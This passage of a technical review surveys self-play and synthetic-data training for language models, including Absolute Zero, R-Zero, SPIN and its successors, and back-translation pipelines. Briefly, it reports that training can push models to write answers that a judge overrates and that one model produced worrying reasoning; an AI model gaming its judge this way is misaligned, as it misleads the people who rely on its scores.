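Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used Python to judge the answers. One model both proposes tasks and solves them. To propose a task, it writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the true output. The model then has to work out one of these three parts from the other two. For a program that sorts a list and returns the second item, it might be given the input [3, 1, 2] and have to predict the output, 2, or be given the output and have to find an input that produces it. In a third type of task, it has to write the program.

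The solver receives a reward for a correct answer. The proposer receives $1 - s$, where $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, but nothing if all succeed or all fail. The proposer's reward is therefore highest for tasks that are hard but solvable.

With no external training examples, a 7-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 10.9 points on maths benchmarks, and a version specialised in code improved by 15.2. Across code and maths, the method scored an average of 1.8 points higher than earlier methods trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. Larger models gained more, improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. This is strong evidence that a model can write its own curriculum. It is weaker evidence that a model can judge its own answers, because Python checks them and its results stay the same as the model changes.

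Python also checks only the result, so it would not catch problems in the model's reasoning when the output is correct. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama-3.1 8B model trained this way occasionally wrote worrying chains of thought.

R-Zero, also from 2025, has no such checker. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes questions, and another, the solver, answers each of them several times. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes how the two take turns to train, with the solver's most common answer serving as the correct one. The challenger's reward, as *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives it, is

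$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer. The reward is highest for questions on which the solver agrees with itself half the time.

Suppose five of the solver's eight attempts give 12 and three give 15. The challenger earns 0.75, and the solver trains towards 12. If the correct answer is 15, this training makes the solver give the wrong answer more often. Voting helps when the solver is usually right. With two possible answers and nine attempts, a solver that is right 60% of the time produces the correct label 73% of the time, but one that is right 40% of the time does so only 27% of the time. The challenger's reward favours questions near 50%, where the labels are least reliable.

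*Absolute Zero* avoids this problem because it checks answers by running Python. It can reward a question that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, whereas R-Zero always counts a minority answer as wrong.

Later work still uses labels that change as the solver changes, but alters other parts of the loop. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) works without training the challenger, but still builds each round's labels from the current solver's answers. *Beyond Uncertainty* rewards questions on which several versions of the solver disagree.

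Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, repeatedly trained two maths models on labels that the models had generated. By the third round, average scores had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 45.3 to 50.6 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Further rounds brought little improvement or made the models worse. The gains ended at about the point where the generation-verification gap closed in Song and colleagues' experiments.

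"Data-free" can also be misleading. *Socratic-Zero* (2025) uses the term for a method that requires a starting set of problems and a fixed teacher model. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, discloses its human supervision in the title. All of these loops start with a model already trained on a large body of human text.

Models also tend to ask a narrow range of questions when they have no examples to start from. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 questions each and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. With no examples, the estimate was 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4 and 11.1 for GPT-5.5. Prompting with a whole dataset of existing instructions raised the estimate to 29.1.

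### Tasks that no program can check

Most self-play research has focused on code and mathematics, according to a survey by Yu and colleagues. Results in other subjects are less settled. *Dr. Zero* (2026) notes that data-free loops often do poorly on open-domain questions because they lack varied data and tools, and gives its model a search engine. *G-Zero* (2026) applies zero-data self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the challenger and solver.

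Judging remains a problem even for stronger models. Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of answers in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead a judge. GPT-5.1 chose the better answer in 54% of the pairs and Gemini 3 Flash in 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The pairs were deliberately difficult, so these figures do not describe ordinary judging. But training tends to produce such cases, because a model gets a higher score by writing answers that its judge overrates.

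When the judges also received a written list of criteria for the task, GPT-5.1's accuracy rose to 75% and Gemini 3 Flash's to 80%. Such a list can stay fixed while the model changes, so it can partially substitute for Python on open-ended tasks, but the model still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion.

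## 2024 to 2026: why self-play runs peaked and how the objective was changed

Later runs of SPIN improved for a few rounds and then got worse, even though its demonstrations stay the same from round to round, which should protect it from the drift of a loop whose judge keeps changing. *Triplets Better than Pairs* ran SPIN with 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations, starting from the same fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues had used. The model's average over ten benchmarks rose from 38.56 to 40.07 after one round, and was 39.84, 41.14, 40.92 and 40.62 in the rounds that followed. SFT on all 200,000 examples reached 42.01.

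In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found a peak at iteration 2, the third round, because both papers count from zero. On a slightly different set of ten benchmarks, their SPIN averages were 46.69, 47.53, 48.25, 47.78 and 47.26. A second run, from the pre-trained Mistral-7B, peaked at 49.33 in the third round and ended at 48.57.

### How much the reruns show

The two papers come from one group at Nanjing University and Alibaba and have the same first author, so they are not independent replications. Both peaks probably come from a single trained model, because the third-round SPIN scores for the fine-tuned model match to two decimal places on all eight benchmarks the papers share.

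Scores for the other rounds differ, sometimes by a lot. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a minimum length, the fifth-round score is 22.88 in one paper and 11.75 in the other. In *Triplets Better than Pairs*, the SPIN run from Mistral-7B peaks in the first round instead of the third.

Neither paper states the learning rate or $\lambda$ used for SPIN, so it is also unclear whether these runs kept the original schedule for them. Both papers took the rejected answers only from the latest checkpoint, not from the last two, and ran a fifth round, which the original experiment did not have.

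Wang and colleagues report all six benchmarks from the original experiment, so the averages can be compared directly:

| SPIN run | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | not run |
| Wang and colleagues | 57.39 | 59.24 | 60.46 | 61.18 | 60.58 | 60.21 |

The two runs look similar for three rounds and diverge in the fourth, when Chen and colleagues made the steps much smaller. This fits the step-size calculation for SPIN, where a small $\lambda$ is safe only if training stops well short of the minimum.

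Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a separate group, provide indirect support in *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*. They ran SPIN on Llama 3.1 8B, following its official implementation. The average over the same six benchmarks rose from 63.93 to 64.82 in the first round and then stayed between 64.73 and 64.88, so SPIN soon stopped helping but did not make the model worse. Because the starting models differ, settling the question would require a rerun that changes only the schedule.

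### Does the training signal vanish?

Both papers from the Nanjing group attribute the problem to the loss itself. If the opponent's answer is identical to the demonstration, the two log-ratios in the SPIN loss cancel. The loss is then 0.693 for every possible model, so minimizing it does not favor one model over another.

That is correct for identical answers. But a model that matches the distribution of the demonstrations does not reproduce each one. Suppose 80% of the demonstrations for a prompt give answer A and 20% give B, and the model has the same proportions. The demonstration and the model's answer agree in 68% of pairs. In 16% the demonstration is A and the model wrote B, and in the remaining 16% it is the other way round. If the new model scores A higher than B by $g$, the average loss is

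$$0.68\,\ell(0) + 0.16\,\big[\ell(g) + \ell(-g)\big]$$

This comes to 0.693 when $g$ is 0, 0.732 when it is 1 or −1, and 0.832 when it is 2 or −2. With any strictly convex loss, the current model is the unique minimum if every answer has a nonzero probability. In SPIN, Chen and colleagues apply the loss to the difference between the scores. SPACE prints the SPIN loss as the difference between two separate losses, which would be constant when the distributions match.

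Weak, noisy gradients are a more likely problem. Each pair counts as +1 if the demonstration is A and the model wrote B, −1 if the reverse, and 0 if they agree. At the start of a round, the average of these numbers sets the direction of the update. When the model gives A 20% of the time, the true average is 0.60, and the average for a batch of 64 pairs is typically off by about 0.07. When the model gives A 74% of the time, the true average is only 0.06 but the typical error is still 0.07, so roughly one batch in five pushes the model away from the data. Smaller steps reduce the resulting fluctuations, which is another reason the schedule matters.

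### Higher reward, lower likelihood

*Triplets Better than Pairs* also objects that SPIN's implicit reward is based on the ratio of the new model's probabilities to the old checkpoint's, while the new model generates answers according to its own probabilities alone. Suppose the old checkpoint gives a demonstration a probability of 0.01 and its own answer 0.20, and training changes these to 0.02 and 0.15. The ratios are 2 and 0.75, so the demonstration gets the higher reward, but the new model is still 7.5 times as likely to generate the old checkpoint's answer.

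In the paper's second round of SPIN, the demonstration had a higher reward but a lower likelihood than the model's own answer in nearly half of the samples. Even if a model matched the demonstrations perfectly, the demonstration would be the less likely answer about half the time, because both answers in a pair would come from the same distribution. Length also affects the comparison, since longer answers are usually less likely.

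The average difference in log-likelihood is more informative, since it should be zero for a perfect match. Demonstrations were more likely on average than the model's answers in SPIN's first round, but less likely in the next two rounds.

The strongest evidence of a fault comes from the rewards in SPIN's first round. Wang and colleagues found that the reward fell for both the demonstrations and the model's own answers. It fell more slowly for the demonstrations, so the gap widened as intended, but the demonstrations still became less likely than they had been under the old checkpoint. This is the preference displacement described for DPO. Li and colleagues saw the same decline in training runs without their correction for it.

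When the average log-probability of the demonstrations falls, the SFT loss rises. By that measure, the model moved away from the demonstrations, even though its benchmark scores improved. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the signal vanished because the model had come too close to them.

### Older checkpoints as opponents and references

The earliest repairs kept SPIN's loss and restrained the model with its own past. Besides using two opponents, Alami and colleagues added a second KL penalty for moving away from the original model, $p_{\text{base}}$. The penalty in the opponent's objective becomes

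$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\theta_t}) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$$

Apart from a constant, this equals a single penalty for moving away from a geometric mixture of the two models:

$$p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\, p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha}$$

The mixture replaces the old checkpoint as the reference in the SPIN loss. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary SPIN, while setting it to 0 keeps the reference fixed. Alami and colleagues found that values below 0.8 kept the model so close to the original that its scores hardly improved, and they reported results only for 0.95.

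The added penalty also moves the fixed point, so training becomes more stable but the model matches the demonstrations less closely. Suppose the original model gives answer A 20% of the time, the demonstrations give it 80% of the time, and $\lambda$ is 2. With $\alpha$ at 0.95, exact updates settle at 76% instead of 80%, and with $\alpha$ at 0.8, they settle at 64%.

Another variant uses fictitious play, a method from game theory in which a player trains against the average of the opponent's past strategies. Each earlier checkpoint contributes an equal share of the rejected answers. Combined with the extra penalty, fictitious play brought small gains in writing and science on MT-Bench and a slight loss in reasoning. The gains were larger in ordinary SPIN.

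The new loss has the same kind of mismatch that Alami and colleagues had noted in SPIN, because the rejected answers came from the earlier checkpoints rather than from the geometric mixture. Sampling from that mixture is difficult because multiplying the two models' token probabilities at each step does not give the right probability for the whole answer. They trained a separate sampler to approximate the mixture. This made the derivation more consistent, but the sampler was poor and performance fell from the second round onwards.

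### SPACE: scoring each answer on its own

SPACE addresses the falling likelihood of demonstrations directly. It borrows noise-contrastive estimation, a technique that learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell real samples from artificial ones. Suppose a collection contains $\mu$ model-written answers for every demonstration. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer $u$ is a demonstration is

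$$P(\text{demonstration} \mid u, x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(u \mid x)}{p_{\text{data}}(u \mid x) + \mu\, p_{\theta_t}(u \mid x)}$$

SPACE puts the new model in the place of $p_{\text{data}}$ and trains it to classify each answer correctly. With $r(u) = \log \frac{p_\theta(u \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(u \mid x)}$ and $\mu$ at 1, the setting that Wang and colleagues mainly used, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SPACE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(r(y)) + \log \sigma(-r(y'))\big]$$

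The loss now has separate terms for the demonstration $y$ and the model's answer $y'$. Raising the reward for $y$ lowers the loss, as does lowering the reward for $y'$, but a drop in the reward for $y$ increases its own term even if the reward for $y'$ drops further. If $y$ and $y'$ are identical, the loss still has a unique minimum, at a reward of zero.

The example used for DPO shows the difference. Both answers start with a probability of 0.2:

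| Demonstration, model's answer | SPIN loss ($\lambda$ = 0.1) | SPACE loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2 (no change) | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| 0.4, 0.1 | 0.626 | 0.811 |
| 0.1, 0.01 | 0.585 | 1.147 |

SPIN's loss favours the last row, in which the demonstration has become half as likely. SPACE's loss favours the middle row.

Assuming unlimited data and exact minimisation, Wang and colleagues prove that the model with the lowest loss reproduces $p_{\text{data}}$, whichever opponent wrote the answers, and that a model already at $p_{\text{data}}$ stays there. Under the same assumptions, SPIN also reaches $p_{\text{data}}$ in one round when $\lambda$ is 1, so the theorems do not show that SPACE has a better target than SPIN.

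SPACE's stability may also come partly from the scale of its rewards. Once a demonstration's reward reaches 3, its weight in the update has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05. In SPIN with $\lambda$ at 0.1, a gap of 3 between the two log-ratios still leaves a weight of 0.43. A SPIN run with $\lambda$ at 1 would show how much of the benefit comes from this faster drop in weight and how much from SPACE's separate terms.

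The reward of the demonstrations rose during SPACE's first round and then stayed near zero. Starting from Mistral-7B, the average benchmark score rose over successive rounds from 48.42 to 50.18, 51.48, 51.83, 52.03 and 52.43. GSM8K improved by 8.3 points and IFEval by 12.3. Starting from the fine-tuned model, the average reached 49.00, only 0.75 above SPIN's best round.

SPACE also does not clearly beat Chen and colleagues' original SPIN run. On the six benchmarks used in that run, SPACE raised the fine-tuned model's score from 57.39 to 61.71, a gain of 4.3 points, while SPIN had gained 5.0. The comparison is rough because the evaluation software differed, but it suggests that part of SPACE's lead over SPIN comes from a weak SPIN baseline.

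As in the original SPIN experiment, training for more epochs on the first round's answers helped less than running a second round. Using three answers per prompt instead of one raised the first-round average from 50.18 to 51.25, but by the third round both settings averaged 51.83. Each round took 11.3 hours on eight H100 GPUs with three answers per prompt, compared with 4.0 hours with one.

### T-SPIN: a third answer and no reference model

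*Triplets Better than Pairs* proposes triplet-based self-play fine-tuning (T-SPIN), which makes two changes. It adds a third answer to each prompt, $y_0$, written once by the initial model and kept for every later round. It also removes the old checkpoint from the reward. The loss is

$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \alpha \log p_\theta(y' \mid x)\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(\alpha \log p_\theta(y' \mid x) - \alpha \log p_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

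The first term ranks the demonstration above the latest checkpoint's answer. The second ranks that answer above the initial model's answer, so it can supply a signal even when the demonstration and the latest checkpoint's answer are hard to tell apart. The experiments set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.1, except in the first round, when $\beta$ was 0 because the latest checkpoint and the initial model were the same.

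The reference disappears because the opponent's objective has an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping its answers varied, in place of SPIN's KL penalty. If $c$ is the main player's score, the best opponent is

$$p(y \mid x) \propto e^{\,c(x,y)/\alpha}$$

with no old checkpoint in front. Restricting the score to $c(x,y) = \alpha \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes the model inside the best score the next opponent, by the same step that merged SPIN's two players.

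Starting from the fine-tuned model, T-SPIN averaged 39.75 after the first round and 42.56, 42.79, 43.23 and 43.47 after the next four. Its second-round score was about two points higher than the 40.65 from two epochs of SFT on the same 50,000 examples, and slightly higher than the 42.01 from SFT on four times as much data.

Most of T-SPIN's total gain came from two benchmarks. IFEval rose by 28.3 points and GSM8K by 14.8, while the other eight gained less than one point on average. The IFEval gain is hard to interpret because the fine-tuned model started at 2.76, although its base model, Mistral-7B, scored 23.63. The starting model may have failed mainly because the prompts were in an unfamiliar format. Further SFT also raised its IFEval score, to 19.31.

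The paper's example shows this sort of change. Prompted to write a thank-you card to an organisation that helped in a crisis, the initial model lists ten questions about the organisation. After one round, the model writes a numbered list of thanks to three charities. After two, it writes five questions and then starts a letter. After three, it writes only a letter, with placeholders for the names, as the demonstration does.

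An ablation without the third answer helps to separate the two changes. This version averaged 39.45, 41.63, 41.64 and 41.79 in rounds two to five. Its loss would still be constant, and so provide no training signal, if the demonstration and the model's answer were identical. Yet its average did not fall in the later rounds, so a vanishing signal alone cannot explain SPIN's decline. Including the third answer added 3.1 points in the second round and 1.7 in the fifth. In another test, putting the old checkpoint back into the reward while keeping all three answers lowered the average in every round.

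However, removing the reference model does not always help. Wang and colleagues tried another loss that uses no reference model and divides each log-probability by the answer's length. With this loss, the fine-tuned model's score peaked at 45.80 in the second round, then fell to 44.76, slightly below where it had started.

T-SPIN also gives up SPIN's fixed point. Under the assumptions that Chen and colleagues used for their update, and without the third answer, exact minimisation gives

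$$p_{\theta_{t+1}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ at 1, this update leaves only one model unchanged, the one proportional to the square root of $p_{\text{data}}$. If 80% of the demonstrations give answer A, that model gives A 67% of the time. Adding the third answer, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and an initial model that gives A 20% of the time, raises this only to 68%. A model that already matched the demonstrations would therefore lower its loss by moving away from them. *Triplets Better than Pairs* proves results about the opponent's update and the gradient, but not about which model training converges to. Real training ends long before the exact minimum, which may be why the problem does not show up in the scores.

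The second term adds a risk because it treats every later checkpoint's answers as better than the initial model's. If a round damages the model, the loss still favors the new answers over the old ones. The small $\beta$ limits the harm, and the demonstrations still provide the main signal.

### TPAW: a team of checkpoints

Li and colleagues presented TPAW, short for team-based self-play with dual adaptive weighting, at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It combines the use of old checkpoints with a correction for falling likelihood. From the third round on, the rejected answers come from the three most recent checkpoints, and each of those checkpoints also serves as a reference. For checkpoint $j$, the score is

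$$P_j(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_j}(y \mid x)}$$

Each score enters its own SPIN-like loss, and two weights adjust the result:

- **The demonstration's weight.** If $P_j(x,y)$ is zero or negative, the demonstration is no more likely than it was under checkpoint $j$. TPAW then multiplies its score by 6 inside the loss. In the example where the probabilities fall from 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.01, this raises the loss from 0.585 to 0.753, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged.
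- **The checkpoint's weight.** If $m_j$ is the gap between the demonstration's score and the rejected answer's score, checkpoint $j$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-0.5\,m_j}$. Comparisons that the model handles badly therefore count for more.

Li and colleagues first fine-tuned two models on UltraChat200k, then ran SPIN and TPAW on 50,000 of its examples. V1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard consists of the six benchmarks Chen and colleagues used, and V2 is a harder set.

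| Model and leaderboard | Start | SPIN, rounds 1 to 4 | TPAW, rounds 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, V1 | 56.28 | 57.13, 57.26, 57.47, 57.61 | 57.27, 57.38, 57.65, 57.76 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, V2 | 13.40 | 13.88, 14.17, 14.34, 14.14 | 13.87, 14.61, 14.82, 14.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, V1 | 63.93 | 64.82, 64.73, 64.80, 64.88 | 65.44, 65.64, 66.14, 65.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, V2 | 17.69 | 19.68, 19.59, 19.51, 19.60 | 19.18, 20.35, 20.75, 20.84 |

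TPAW finishes slightly ahead in all four comparisons. Its lead on the Qwen V1 average is 0.15 points, and the standard errors for the individual benchmarks imply an error of about half a point for that average. The error of the difference is probably smaller because both models answer the same questions, but a lead of that size is still weak evidence. The leads of 0.9 and 1.2 points on Llama are more convincing. TPAW also used a schedule much like Chen and colleagues', with a lower learning rate in the last two rounds and $\lambda$ at 5.0 in the fourth, so its stability does not come from the new loss alone.

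Li and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on GSM8K's human-written solutions, one of the few tests of SPIN on human demonstrations. SPIN raised accuracy from about 51% to 54.6% over four rounds, and TPAW raised it to 56.9%. Removing any one part of TPAW lowered accuracy to between 55.4% and 56.0%, but with a standard error of about 1.4 points, these differences are too small to rank the parts. The chosen values of both weights also had the highest final accuracy in the paper's sweeps, so the reported result may slightly overstate TPAW's accuracy.

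Two of the paper's examples show what the extra training can and cannot correct. One problem asks how many pets are in a neighbourhood with 60 dogs, 120 cats and 168 rabbits. The SPIN model works out all three numbers but leaves the cats out of the total and answers 228. The TPAW model correctly answers 348. On another problem, the TPAW model sets up the right multiplication, 252 × 7, but gets 1,784 instead of 1,764.

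### What the new losses leave unchanged

The main experiments with all of these methods used UltraChat, so the models were still trained toward a fixed set of ChatGPT's answers. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to have much to learn from those answers. None of the papers tests whether the methods would help a model that already writes better answers than ChatGPT did in 2023. There is reason to expect they would harm it, because they keep SPIN's rule of always preferring the demonstration to the model's own answer, even when the demonstration is worse.

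Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the demonstrations limits TPAW, and suggest distillation as a direction for future work.

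## 2024 to 2026: training data from documents, with rewritten answers and less seed data

The quality of the demonstrations also limits instruction backtranslation, whose answers are sections of web pages. Few web pages read like a reply to a request. In Li and colleagues' original experiment, only 8% of the candidate pairs met the strictest rating threshold. The experiment also relied on ClueWeb, a corpus of popular pages that requires paid access, and on hand-written rules for extracting sections from the HTML. Open collections of web text are much larger, but their documents often contain redundant material and have lost their original layout.

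### Back-and-forth translation

In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) added a step in which a model rewrites the document as a better answer. Like Li and colleagues, they fine-tuned two copies of a base model on seed pairs, one to write instructions and one to rate the results. They used Llama 2 70B as the base model and took documents from Dolma, an open web corpus. They kept only pairs that scored 5 out of 5. Llama-2-70B-chat, Meta's assistant built from the same base model, then used each instruction and its document to write an improved answer.

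The table gives AlpacaEval win rates against text-davinci-003 for models trained on the resulting data. ShareGPT consists of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and Open Orca consists of GPT-4's answers to existing language tasks.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B, 12,800 pairs | Llama 2 70B, 51,200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma, filtered | 71.70% | 87.42% |
| Dolma, rewritten | 73.44% | 90.52% |
| Dolma, filtered and rewritten | 74.38% | 91.74% |
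| ClueWeb, filtered | 70.77% | 88.18% (41,800 pairs) |
| ShareGPT | 72.69% | 88.56% |
| Open Orca | 74.20% | 87.31% |

Rewriting the filtered data added 2.7 points for the small model and 4.3 for the large one. Filtering before rewriting added only about one point. This makes sense because a rewriter has both the instruction and the page, so it can repair a mismatched pair that a filter could only discard. With 805 test prompts, sampling error is about 1.5 points for each 7B score and 1 point for each 70B score, so the benefit of filtering and the narrow lead over Open Orca at 7B could both be chance. The smaller size of the ClueWeb dataset does not explain its lower score, since 25,600 rewritten pairs were enough for 90.22%.

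### Rewriting compared with distillation

The rewriter, Llama-2-70B-chat, had learned from over a million human annotations. It scored 92.66% on the leaderboard that Li and colleagues used, about one point above the best model in the table. Nguyen and colleagues got worse answers when they used a 7-billion-parameter chat model, or the model that had done the filtering, as the rewriter. Back-and-forth translation is therefore partly distillation, and human preference labels influence the data through the rewriter.

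To test whether the pages still mattered, the researchers gave Llama-2-70B-chat the same 25,600 instructions without the documents. A 70B model trained on these distilled answers had a win rate of 87.58%, 2.6 points below the model trained on rewritten answers. That difference is less than twice its likely sampling error, but the texts themselves also differed. MAUVE measures the similarity between two collections of text on a scale from 0 to 1. Two separate samples of distilled answers scored 0.96, while distilled and rewritten answers scored 0.34, and distilled answers and the original pages scored only 0.03. The rewritten answers also kept much of the web's variety, with slightly fewer distinct three-word sequences than the pages but many more than the distilled answers.

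The student's target shows how rewriting lies between the two older methods. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the distribution of pages paired with instruction $x$, and let $r(z \mid x, y)$ be the probability that the rewriter turns page $y$ into answer $z$. With enough data, the student learns

$$p^*(z \mid x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, r(z \mid x, y)$$

A rewriter that copies the page gives ordinary instruction backtranslation. A rewriter that ignores the page gives distillation.

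Suppose the pages get a certain kind of fact right 90% of the time, while the rewriter alone would be right 60% of the time. If the rewriter keeps the page's version in 80% of cases and substitutes its own in the rest, 84% of the rewritten answers will be right. If only half of the pages are right, the figure falls to 52%, which is worse than the rewriter would do without them. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that both the web text and the rewriting could make a model less factual, and suggest checking the information before training.

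The page can also limit drift if the method runs for several rounds. In the first example, suppose the student matches the accuracy of its training answers and then becomes the rewriter. If it works from the original pages each time, accuracy rises from 84% to 88.8% and then 89.8%, approaching the pages' 90%. If it rewrites its previous answers instead, nothing restores what the first rewrite lost. The page therefore still helps keep the facts accurate, provided the rewriter preserves them. It has much less influence on the wording, and the student now learns to imitate a model's phrasing, which instruction backtranslation had avoided.

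### Training without seed pairs

Both methods need seed pairs to teach the backward model how an instruction relates to its answer. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that requirement in *CYCLE-INSTRUCT*. They borrowed cycle consistency from unsupervised machine translation, where two models translate in opposite directions and a sentence translated by one and then the other should match the original.

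They split raw text into paragraphs and treated every paragraph with a question mark as a source of questions and every other paragraph as an answer. A model reworded the first group into clear questions and polished the second without adding information. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B then went through this cycle:

1. The forward model writes an answer $\hat{a}$ to each collected question $q$.
2. The backward model trains to recover $q$ from $\hat{a}$.
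3. The backward model writes an instruction $\hat{q}$ for each collected answer $a$.
4. The forward model trains to recover $a$ from $\hat{q}$.

The losses in steps 2 and 4 are

$$L_{A \to Q} = -\,\mathbb{E} \log p(q \mid \hat{a}), \qquad L_{Q \to A} = -\,\mathbb{E} \log p(a \mid \hat{q})$$

The second is the backtranslation loss, and the first is the same loss with questions and answers swapped. In both, the collected text is the target and the generated text is only an input, so errors in the generated text do limited harm. The final dataset loses some of this protection because it combines the pairs from both directions. When the collected text was a question, the final model learns from a machine-written answer. Such pairs make up half of the data in some experiments and 13% in the one that used WikiHow articles.

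The scores below are averages over four tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. The seeded baselines used 5% to 20% of the original pairs, and the table shows the best of them.

| Source of the text | Before training | Best seeded backtranslation | Cycle-Instruct | Cycle-Instruct, filtered | All original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 47.13 | 50.84 | 53.24 | 54.17 | 54.99 |
| Dolly | 47.13 | 48.03 | 51.07 | 51.00 | 53.45 |
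| Open Assistant dialogues | 47.13 | 50.75 | 51.72 | 51.98 | 51.69 |
| WikiHow articles | 47.13 | 49.63 | 50.62 | 51.07 | 50.97 |

The seed-free method beat seeded backtranslation on all four, but the baselines were weak. As Shen and colleagues describe them, the baselines had no rating step, and unrated web pairs brought no improvement in Li and colleagues' ablations. The supervision in the last column is also not entirely human, because GPT-4o mini wrote the instructions for the WikiHow articles, which come without them.

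The cycle itself uses no stronger model. But in the Alpaca-GPT4 experiment, the researchers used answers written by GPT-4, separated from their instructions, as the raw text, so that run was still a form of distillation. The WikiHow run is a fairer test of learning from ordinary documents, and its gain over the base model was about half as large.

### What a round trip can check

After training, Shen and colleagues filtered the pairs by reconstruction. They passed the generated half of each pair through the opposite model, measured the result's distance from the original text in an embedding space (where texts with similar meanings lie close together), and dropped the 5% of pairs with the largest distances. This changed the averages in the table by −0.07 to +0.93 points.

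Such a check can detect an instruction that misses the point of its answer. In Li and colleagues' data, for example, a sports-coaching brochure is paired with a request for advice on materials for parents. A forward model would probably respond to that request with general advice quite unlike the brochure, and the pair would fail.

But two models can be consistent with each other and both be wrong. In the translation example, the correct English versions of the German sentences A and B are *a* and *b*. If the reverse model always writes *b* for A and *a* for B, the forward model learns to turn *b* into A and *a* into B. Every round trip then returns the original sentence even though every translation is wrong, and the swap can't be detected from unpaired text. It is unlikely in practice because both models start from the same pre-trained model, which can already roughly match questions to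 answers.

A page with a false claim can also become training data. If an article claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the backward model can write a suitable question for it, and a forward model trained on such articles can reproduce the claim.

Reconstruction has a further bias towards instructions that give the answer away. For any forward model,

$$-\,\mathbb{E} \log p(a \mid \hat{q}) \;\geq\; H(A) - I(A; \hat{Q})$$

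where $H(A)$ is the entropy of the answers and $I(A; \hat{Q})$ is the amount of information that the instructions carry about them. The more of the answer an instruction contains, the lower this bound, so an instruction that repeats the whole text would reconstruct it best. Cycle-Instruct does not train its backward model to do this, because each model treats the other's output as a fixed input. The filter still favours such pairs. It can also reject a good pair for an open-ended request, since a request for a short story has countless good answers and the reconstruction will rarely resemble the original.

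An example from Dolly, a dataset of human-written tasks, shows how much a generated instruction can differ from the original. The original instruction was to classify humans and six kinds of animal as having two legs or four, and the answer gives the number of legs for each. From this answer, seeded backtranslation produced a request for a program that prints the number of legs of an animal. The new method produced a request to extract nouns and verbs from a sentence after one cycle, and a request to classify words such as "dog" and "run" as nouns or verbs after two.

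Shen and colleagues present this as progress because the task type is now right. But the instruction still doesn't match the answer, and the request for a program was arguably closer. GPT-4o mini gave 500 of the method's Dolly pairs an average of 9.90 out of 10 for relevance, so either such mismatches are rare or the scoring was lenient. Repeating the method raised Dolly's average from 51.07 to 53.13 over three cycles, but later cycles brought no gain on the Open Assistant dialogues.

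### Documents as material for a stronger model

Other pipelines use documents mainly to give a capable model something to write about. *EuroLLM-9B* (Martins, Alves and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 9-billion-parameter model for 35 languages, including all 24 official languages of the European Union. In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated a million instructions from web pages and imagined users. In *HSS-Synth*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for the humanities and social sciences.

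| Pipeline | Who wrote the instructions | Who wrote the answers | Model in training | Distillation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martins and colleagues | Llama 3 or an earlier EuroLLM | The same model, with the document | EuroLLM-9B | In part |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 70B Instruct, in preference training | Llama 3 8B base | Yes |
| Peng and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | The same model, with the document | Mainly Qwen3-8B base | Yes |

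For EuroLLM, the generating model received a document, a language and a task category, and wrote a relevant instruction. It then answered the instruction using the document. This is a practical way to get examples in languages with few human-written instructions. In the original form of backtranslation, a page in Maltese would have been the target output, so the trained model would have learned from a native writer's sentences. Here the page is part of the input, and EuroLLM learns from Maltese written by Llama 3 or an earlier EuroLLM, including any awkward phrasing, though the facts may come from the page.

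These pairs were part of a training set of 1.95 million examples, so the finished model's scores do not isolate their effect. Martins and colleagues describe another part of the set as human-written, but it includes Magpie, a dataset that Peng and colleagues classify as fully automated.

### Imagined users

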